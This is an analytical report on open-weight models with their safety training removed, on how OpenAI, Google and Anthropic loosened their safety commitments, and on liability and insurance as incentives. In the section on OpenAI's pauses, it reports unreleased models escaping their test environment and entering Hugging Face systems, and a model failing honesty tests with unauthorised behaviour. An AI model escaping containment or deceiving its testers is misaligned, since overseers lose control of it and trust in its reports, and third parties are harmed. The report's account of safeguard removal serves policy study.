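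The number of open-weight models with their safety training removed has grown quickly. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Many of the 6,000 are probably copies, since 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals by March, counting all methods. But new originals also appeared faster, averaging about 89 a month through October 2025 and about 338 a month after that, as the work became easier to automate.

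Altered models are still a small share of the models on Hugging Face. The site had more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj counted, so the 8,608 repositories with altered models made up about 0.4 percent.

### How often altered models comply

Both of the 2025 studies also tested a sample of models on harmful requests:

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored models tested | 20 | 84 |
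| Models with safeguards, for comparison | 5 | 22 |
| Requests | 50 | 55 |
| What counted as compliance | A full or partial answer, as judged by an AI model | Any answer without a known refusal phrase |
| Compliance, uncensored models | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Compliance, comparison models | 19.2% | 23.1% |

The difference is large in each study, though neither figure is a good estimate for the average altered model. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by a rule that favoured large and recent ones. They had roughly 14 to 70 billion parameters, while the most common size in the full sample was about 8 billion. The comparison group had only five models. One complied with 39 percent of the requests, and the other four averaged about 14 percent.

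The choice of requests matters even more. Some of Sokhansanj's requests were plainly dangerous, such as one for instructions to make an illegal drug. Others were "unsafe" only under Chinese regulations, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people would consider refusing to write that poem a defect. The unaltered models already answered an unusually large share of the requests about social stability in China, which raised their average compliance rate. On requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent, so the overall averages understate the change for some of the more serious requests.

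Lin and colleagues provide a better comparison by testing some altered models alongside the models they were made from. Compliance rose from 21 to 78 percent in one group and from 13 to 68 percent in another, which had been altered in a different way. The groups were small, but the comparison largely rules out the possibility that the altered models were different to begin with.

Neither study tested whether the answers would work. Lin and colleagues had AI models rate the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models' answers averaged about 4.2, compared with 1.9 for the other models. An answer could get a high rating even if it gave a recipe that would fail in a laboratory.

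The danger also depends on how capable the original model was, and open models have been catching up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, judges that this Chinese open model, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

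Sokhansanj concludes that a model loses little of its ability when its safeguards are removed. The study's evidence for this is limited, because Sokhansanj recorded only how often the altered models produced errors or nonsense, which was about 3 percent of the time, and didn't test how well they did ordinary work.

### What download counts don't prove

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in the sample. Models from five accounts received 60.6 percent of those downloads, and models from 20 accounts received 85.8 percent. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and counted more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The altered models' total is about 1.4 percent of that figure, although the two studies cover different periods.

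Download counts can overstate the number of users. If a developer's cloud server fetches a fresh copy of a model every day, one user adds 365 downloads in a year. Other errors make the count too low. Hugging Face gave no figure for 837 of the repositories, and its count leaves out copies that people get from other sites or alter privately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates, because the public counts are less precise.

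Download totals can also mislead when "uncensored" is defined broadly. The most downloaded "uncensored" model in the study by Lin and colleagues is an ordinary base model that had no safeguards to remove. It has almost 20 million downloads, and the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in the study.

Even an exact count of users wouldn't show how much harm they did. People run these models on their own machines, so no company has a record of the requests. Someone who downloads an altered model may use it once, out of curiosity, or every day to write fraudulent emails.

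### Who wants a model that doesn't refuse

Developers' descriptions of their models suggest that they remove safety training for sexual content much more often than for hacking. About 44 percent of the models that Lin and colleagues found offered uncensored content in general, and 30 percent offered sexual or similarly explicit role-play. Fewer than 4 percent advertised offensive cybersecurity. Of 52 web services built on such models, 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. These counts don't measure harm, and a single hacking tool could do more damage than hundreds of role-play bots.

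Estimates of malicious use vary widely. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications by hand. They classified 14 (6 percent) as malicious, all for explicit role-play or stories, and considered most of the rest benign. Part of the gap may reflect a real change in use, but 10a Labs also used a different definition of malicious and an AI classifier of unknown accuracy.

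The evidence of criminal interest is clearer, though it consists of individual cases. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums, some with instructions for beginners. They also describe a paid role-play service built on such models, where users had created prompts involving child sexual abuse. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building.

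There are also good reasons to want a model with its safety training removed. Safety training makes models refuse some harmless requests. A security researcher may need working attack code to test a defence, and police can use an altered model to simulate a terrorist plot. Privacy is a common reason to run a model at home, but it doesn't require removing refusals, because an unaltered open-weight model offers the same privacy.

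A more political argument is that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. A developer who distributes software for altering models told NPR that this control creates "a stifling intellectual climate". The developer also warned that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they could entrench their power. The Taiwan poem is a good example, because some of the refusals that companies train into models may reflect a government's political demands rather than any danger.

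However, altered models in these tests became more willing to help in every category of harm. Someone who only wants a Chinese model to discuss Taiwan may also get one that will write a phishing email. Sokhansanj suggests letting people adjust a model to their own values, so they have less reason to remove all its safeguards. That might satisfy users annoyed by false refusals, but it wouldn't deter criminals.

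### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove refusals, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material.

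The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections added after training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks, and the filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. A company that filtered its data this way would therefore lose very little ground to rivals, except among customers who need the biology that was removed.

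But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it doesn't affect models that have already been released. It works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer can leave papers on enhancing pathogens out of the training data, but a model that is good at finding and fixing security flaws has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

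Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards survive later alteration. They simulate attempts to remove the safeguards and adjust the model until those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences, and warned that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

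A lock on a nuclear weapon only has to hold until guards or troops recover the weapon, but someone trying to remove a downloaded model's safety training has unlimited time and can practise on as many copies as they like. If one person succeeds, they can share the result with everyone else, which a thief who unlocks a warhead can't do.

A leading open model of 2026 had much weaker safeguards than this research might suggest. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison.

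### Staged release

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are released, so some delay releasing them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners had access in the meantime. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as a temporary guardrail. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have an ongoing requirement that organisations register for their most capable hacking models.

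A delay can help defenders fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Fasano and colleagues write that the partners with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But they had about five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. A two-week lead leaves very little time to find flaws, write fixes and get everyone to install them.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to an article on a web-hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the testers had removed its safety restrictions.

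Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in early October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The lack of public cases does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of how often criminals use the model, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

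Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also help people who protect computer systems. A small organisation that can't get approved access to a closed model can use an open one on its own software. A column in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "unwinnable". It says governments should concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. This argument applies better to hacking, where defenders can install fixes, than to biological weapons, where there is no equivalent of a quick software update.

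### Rules at hosting sites

Hugging Face can take models down from its site, but its rules don't clearly cover most models whose safety training has been removed. Its content policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans material designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses anything will help with such tasks, but its creator may not have designed it for them.

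The company seems to enforce the policy unevenly. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Other models by the same creator stayed up, as did similarly marketed models from other developers. The company didn't answer questions about the difference. If it acts mainly on how people describe their models, developers can avoid removal by describing them more blandly, which would also make altered models harder for researchers to count.

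Much of the moderation depends on users reporting what they find. Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5 percent of the uncensored models they studied as violating its policy, citing the models' "Not For All Audiences" label. But Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the label is meant to help people avoid violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. The label is probably better evidence that a model produces adult material than that Hugging Face found a violation.

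Deleting a model from one page also leaves its copies elsewhere. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other sites. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce supply, and that accounts that make compressed copies are a more promising target. Three of these accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The US Environmental Protection Agency used similar reasoning when it targeted large sellers of kits for removing truck emissions controls. But it could fine those sellers, whereas a hosting site can only close an account, and the owner can open another.

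Image models provide some evidence of what happens after a mass deletion. The site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people's likenesses after changing its policy in May 2025. 404 Media traced some of them to Hugging Face in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If the 5,000 in the headline all came from Civitai, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared there. Others may have moved to sites that nobody checked. The figures suggest that deletion can make models harder to find without eliminating them.

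Hale (2026), in *'The planets aligned'*, reported in September that the chipmaker Nvidia had confirmed a deal to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Inside the Suits, in *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027 and lists Nvidia's promises, including one that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. That promise would be hard to reconcile with a strict rule against altered models.

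### Whether fewer refusals win users

If users strongly preferred models that refuse less, developers would have a competitive reason to weaken safety training before release. Some companies see a market for such models. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that paid for an altered model and sells access to it alongside ordinary ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. But OpenAI made that model more capable at the same time, so any new users may have come for its abilities. The company also requires organisations to register for its most capable hacking models, which is very different from removing refusals for everyone.

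The available figures for open models don't suggest that refusals drive many users away. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers, and found only one uncensored model among 529. Low demand could explain that, but so could hosting companies' fear of legal trouble or bad publicity.

Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Unaltered Qwen models complied with fewer of Sokhansanj's unsafe requests than Meta's unaltered Llama model, yet a single unaltered Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the altered models in the study combined. Users probably chose it for its ability, size and licence, and those who disliked its refusals could remove them later. That option weakens the competitive case for shipping an open model without safeguards, since the developer can include them and still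 keep the users who don't want them.

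## How AI companies have rewritten their own safety commitments

The safeguards on an AI model usually reflect commitments that the company wrote itself and can rewrite. Some of these commitments restrict how customers may use the model. Others belong to a safety framework, which sets out the tests and protections that the company will complete before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. In an OpenAI policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules".

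Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each loosened a prominent safety commitment. The old and new wordings are public, so the changes are easy to verify. But the wordings are evidence only of what a company promised, since it can ignore a published commitment or remain careful after removing one.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Biddle (2024), in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. It still prohibited using ChatGPT to design a bomb, but no longer ruled out using it to help an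 army with logistics or planning.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the change was part of a rewrite that made the policy clearer and easier to apply. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Felix wouldn't say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general. OpenAI then gave a more specific reason, quoted by Army Technology: it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, and it was unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy prohibited such work.

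Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. She also pointed to Microsoft, a large defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software.

OpenAI's complaint about the old wording was fair, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved it. OpenAI instead deleted the whole term, which allowed much more, and two years later it agreed to supply the Pentagon for all lawful purposes. The DARPA work also suggests that OpenAI's practice had departed from its policy before the policy changed.

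### Google's weapons pledge

Google pledged in 2018 not to pursue certain uses of AI, after an outcry over its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The company let the contract lapse and published a set of principles, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. A section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" covered weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

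*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) uses screenshots to confirm that Google removed that section on February 4, 2025. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). They replace a list of things Google would not build with a description of how it will build anything.

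Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited a "global competition" for "AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025). They wanted democracies to lead, and companies and governments with shared values to work together. *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (TRT World, 2025) reports that they also argued that the technology had changed since 2018.

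EPIC called the replacement vague and the change a broken promise. A letter published by Senator Markey's office made a similar complaint and added that Google's post barely mentioned the promises the company had dropped. Google announced the change a few weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is consistent with Google wanting government business but doesn't prove it.

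The competition Hassabis and Manyika described is mostly between countries. They argue that a democracy weakens itself if its best AI companies won't help defend it. That is a serious reason to drop a weapons pledge, whatever Google's rivals are doing, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped the limit on surveillance.

The pledge never kept Google out of all military work. The 2018 principles allowed other work for armed forces, and Markey's letter cites a 2021 *Wired* article on Google's renewed efforts to win Pentagon work. The removal of the pledge does not prove that Google has since built a weapon.

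### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower on OpenAI's own scale. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced that scale with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

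In the post announcing the change, OpenAI presented the clause as a way of "responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". It set four conditions and judges for itself whether it has met them. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly admit any adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

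That April, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics of the new framework. Critics also objected that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

Under the clause, OpenAI will show restraint as long as its rivals do, which is the logic of an assurance game. The condition about overall risk relies on the argument that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little danger. That can be true for each company even when the small additions sum to a large one. Suppose the first unguarded model creates a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and each further one adds 0.1 percentage points. Ten more companies would together double the risk to 2 percent, though each could call its own addition small.

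The promise to announce any adjustment is therefore the most useful part of the clause for outsiders, because they could then at least argue about whether the rival's safeguards were weaker.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the protections weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

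The policy always had an exception for what competitors did. Williams and Freund trace how it grew:

| Version | How a rival's behaviour could affect Anthropic's protections |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without "equivalent" ones |
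| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic will adopt the strongest protections if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the language that implied a pause. It divides the old promises into commitments that Anthropic will keep regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. The commitments include its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously planned to provide on its own.

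A less noticed change affects AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy drops that threshold. The remaining one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and even then the policy only recommends a "strong argument" about safety.

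Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that the world may become less safe if a careful company stops alone, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

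Anthropic's other reason was that staff had a motive to conclude that a model hadn't reached a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. To replace the pause, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "no hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports must explain why the company decided to go ahead, and they also cover some models that only its own staff use.

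Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people think the pause was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the old promises "implied", but others argue they were stronger than that. Williams and Freund worried that a weaker promise from the company that invented these frameworks would give others an excuse to weaken theirs. They also thought public debate would suffer, because a company that halted its own work would send governments a strong warning, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends a release probably won't.

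They ended up with a more favourable view than they began with. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted it to argue that each extra risk was small. They preferred the open admission. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause.

The change in the starting point may matter more than the removal of the word "pause". If two companies each change their protections only when the other does, both stay where they started, whether their protections were strong or weak. Version 2.0 was closer to starting with strong protections and lowering them only if a rival did, while version 3.0 is closer to starting with weaker ones and raising them only if a rival did. Anthropic softened this by promising a significant effort to match any rival whose protections are more effective, if the cost is comparable,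 but that only helps if some rival adopts such protections first.

Anthropic also changes the policy more often now, which may mean it has become easier to change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in the 29 months up to version 3.0 and four more by July 8, 2026. Some of these revisions may be minor, but a competitor deciding how far to trust the policy has to allow for further changes.

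### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its model development, a step Anthropic had stopped promising to take. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives two causes for the first pause. An unreleased model had escaped its test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. The company stopped its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

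The new safeguards did not prevent another escape a month later, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The models had exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause.

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised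 behaviour. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. At the end of the month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing was a competitive disadvantage, and proposed shared limits for every leading developer.

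These decisions are the best evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI held back a finished product despite being in a close race. Its written framework also seems to have contributed, since the first pause came partly from a threshold that OpenAI had defined in advance. Lehane cites the framework too, saying it requires OpenAI to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough.

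The sacrifice was limited, though. Eleven days is 3 percent of a year, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after the first pause began. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for commercial reasons. Both pauses followed actual escapes, one of which harmed another company, so continuing would have carried obvious legal and political risks, especially as AI executives were about to meet President Trump. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that only its own tests had revealed.

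OpenAI may also have lost less than usual by pausing, because it was short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. The report does not connect the shortage to the training pause. It also describes Altman raising the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, who might be hard to persuade.

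### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, describes signatories including safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible, who rarely agree with one another. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. Some have commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

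The charge about pledges refers to the February revision. Anthropic had already publicly answered that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. "Quietly" describes that revision poorly, because the company announced it in a post (Anthropic, 2026) and its drafter defended it at length. The word better fits the 2024 revision, when Anthropic widened the exception for competitors in a footnote.

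The organisers' strongest charge, which doesn't depend on the policy text, is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and new shareholders may be less patient with a pause than the founders were. Anthropic's argument that it must stay at the front to do safety research is at least consistent with both messages. But the same argument would justify almost any loosening of its safety commitments that kept it there, so critics have reason to ask what Anthropic would refuse to give up.

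The dispute with the Pentagon is a partial answer. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it received the Pentagon's ultimatum, but still refused to give up its two use restrictions.

### Competition or poor drafting

If competition erodes voluntary promises, companies are likely to drop those that would hold them back while rivals continue, and keep those that burden them little. Anthropic roughly fits this pattern. It dropped its promise to pause and turned the most expensive security standard into a recommendation, but kept the protections it had already paid for and added reports. Google's pledge also fits, since the company operated under it for more than six years and then cited global competition when removing it.

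Poor drafting explains other changes better than competition does, since a company with no rivals would also have had to make them. A ban on "military" use could cover harmless cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised safety standards for its higher levels that it never clearly defined, and Karnofsky says the highest level of security isn't currently possible for anyone.

The two explanations overlap in Anthropic's case. A promise to pause regardless of what others do is badly designed mainly because competitors may keep going. The exception in the first version shows that Anthropic's drafters saw this problem from the start.

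These four revisions are famous because they loosened a policy, so the fact that all four did is weak evidence that they weren't honest repairs. Honest repairs might be expected to tighten a policy about as often as they loosen it, and the same documents did become stricter elsewhere. Anthropic added a category for AI that sabotages the training of its successors, and OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any major training run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out this practice.

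A fairer test would classify each change in every revision of all 12 frameworks as stricter or looser. If competition is the cause, the looser changes should come soon after rivals' releases and mostly affect promises that are expensive to keep. Corrections to bad drafting should make some promises stricter and others looser, with little connection to what rivals are doing.

Rules that bind every company would better test whether competition is why Anthropic turned commitments into recommendations. Anthropic says it will adopt stronger protections if its competitors do, so it should restore those commitments once the law requires them of everyone else. If it still resisted, its argument about competitors would look like an excuse. State laws that require companies to publish a framework don't yet provide that test, because they leave most of the content to the company. OpenAI (2026) has written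 a separate document to meet the Californian and European rules, and says its own framework goes beyond them. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the extra practices, since no law requires them.

Internal records could settle individual cases, as Boeing's contract with Southwest did for simulator training. If an early draft of OpenAI's policy exempted cybersecurity but kept the ban on warfare, and a manager's note with it mentioned lost military sales, that would be strong evidence that competition drove the change. A record of lawyers struggling to decide what "military" meant would support the company's own explanation.

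## Studies of liability, insurance and mandatory standards

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and the company can't rewrite that law as it can its own safety policy. If leaving out a safeguard would expose the company to high enough damages, the safeguard is worth having even if rivals do without one.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A firm that must pay for all the harm can expect damages of $5 million a year on average without the safeguard and $0.5 million with it. Spending $2 million to avoid $4.5 million makes sense whatever the firm's rivals do. More generally, the safeguard pays for itself if

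c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × min(D, W)

where c is its annual cost, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with it, D is the harm, W is the most the firm could pay, and q is the chance that a court makes it pay.

| Situation | Expected damages avoided per year | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm always pays in full | $4.5 million | Yes |
| The firm has only $100 million | $0.9 million | No |
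| Victims can prove who was responsible one time in three | $1.5 million | No |
| The firm is immune from lawsuits | $0 | No |

Someone defrauded with the help of an uncensored AI model may never learn which model was used, whereas investigators can usually identify who made an airliner that crashed, as they did with the 737 MAX.

Insurance can solve the problem of a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. If the law requires $500 million of cover, even a small firm has to pay a premium that reflects the whole risk. But the premium encourages safety only if the insurer charges firms with the safeguard less. If everyone pays the same, a firm saves $2 million by leaving the safeguard out.

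### Workers' compensation and safety inspections

US employers buy insurance that pays workers injured on the job, whoever was at fault, so proving responsibility is much easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. In return, workers give up the right to sue their employer. Large employers with many accidents pay higher premiums.

Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of US households with new federal data on deaths at work. They found that the death rate was lower where workers' compensation benefits were higher, and estimated that deaths would rise by more than 20 percent without the insurance. The study didn't follow employers before and after a change in the law, so other differences between workplaces could explain part of the result.

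The insurance also had a lower net cost to employers than their premiums, because workers with better benefits accepted lower wages. It improves safety less in very small firms, whose premiums don't depend on their own accident records.

Early US safety regulation put much less money at stake. In the late 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had less than a 1 percent chance of inspecting a typical firm in a given year. An inspection led to about two citations, with average penalties below $200 each, so the expected fine was about $4 a year, even though the rules applied to every employer. Even in 2010, OSHA's penalties came to less than $150 million, while employers spent nearly $72 billion on workers' compensation.

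Inspections can still reduce injuries at the firms that receive them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested the objection that such regulation damages competitiveness. It compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones it had not inspected. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had a bad year, which tend to improve anyway.

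After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The researchers found no decline in sales, jobs, creditworthiness or firm survival. The US Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate because the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves. A sample of this size could also miss a small decline. But the inspected firms were competing with uninspected ones, so a serious handicap should have been visible.

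Employers may also object less to safety rules that bind every firm. An article from the Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that employers resisted early workplace safety rules less than one might have expected. It suggests that applying the rules to all employers removed the competitive disadvantage of complying.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Liability can also make people less careful if they expect someone else to pay for an accident. The General Aviation Revitalization Act, a 1994 US law, made it possible to measure this effect by barring most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. About 70 percent of the fleet was already that old.

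Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used records of US small aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Manufacturers had built the older planes long before liability law stopped covering them, so the law could not change how safe their designs were. Any sudden change in accidents when a plane lost coverage probably came from its owner or pilot.

Helland and Tabarrok found that a plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11 percent after its maker became immune from liability. The fall was almost the same among planes that turned 18 after the law passed. The effect disappeared when they tested 1987 as a false date for the law, which suggests that reaching 18 doesn't by itself explain the fall. The reduction is 13.6 percent in the published version, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

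Part of the improvement came from less flying. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent, and night flying, which is more dangerous and was already uncommon, fell by about two-thirds. Owners and pilots also took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans.

These results don't show that makers would build equally safe aircraft if nobody could sue them, because the study by design covered aircraft that were already built. The effect also depends on users having a lot of control over safety, as pilots do when they can stay on the ground in bad weather. People living downwind of a chemical plant have very little such control.

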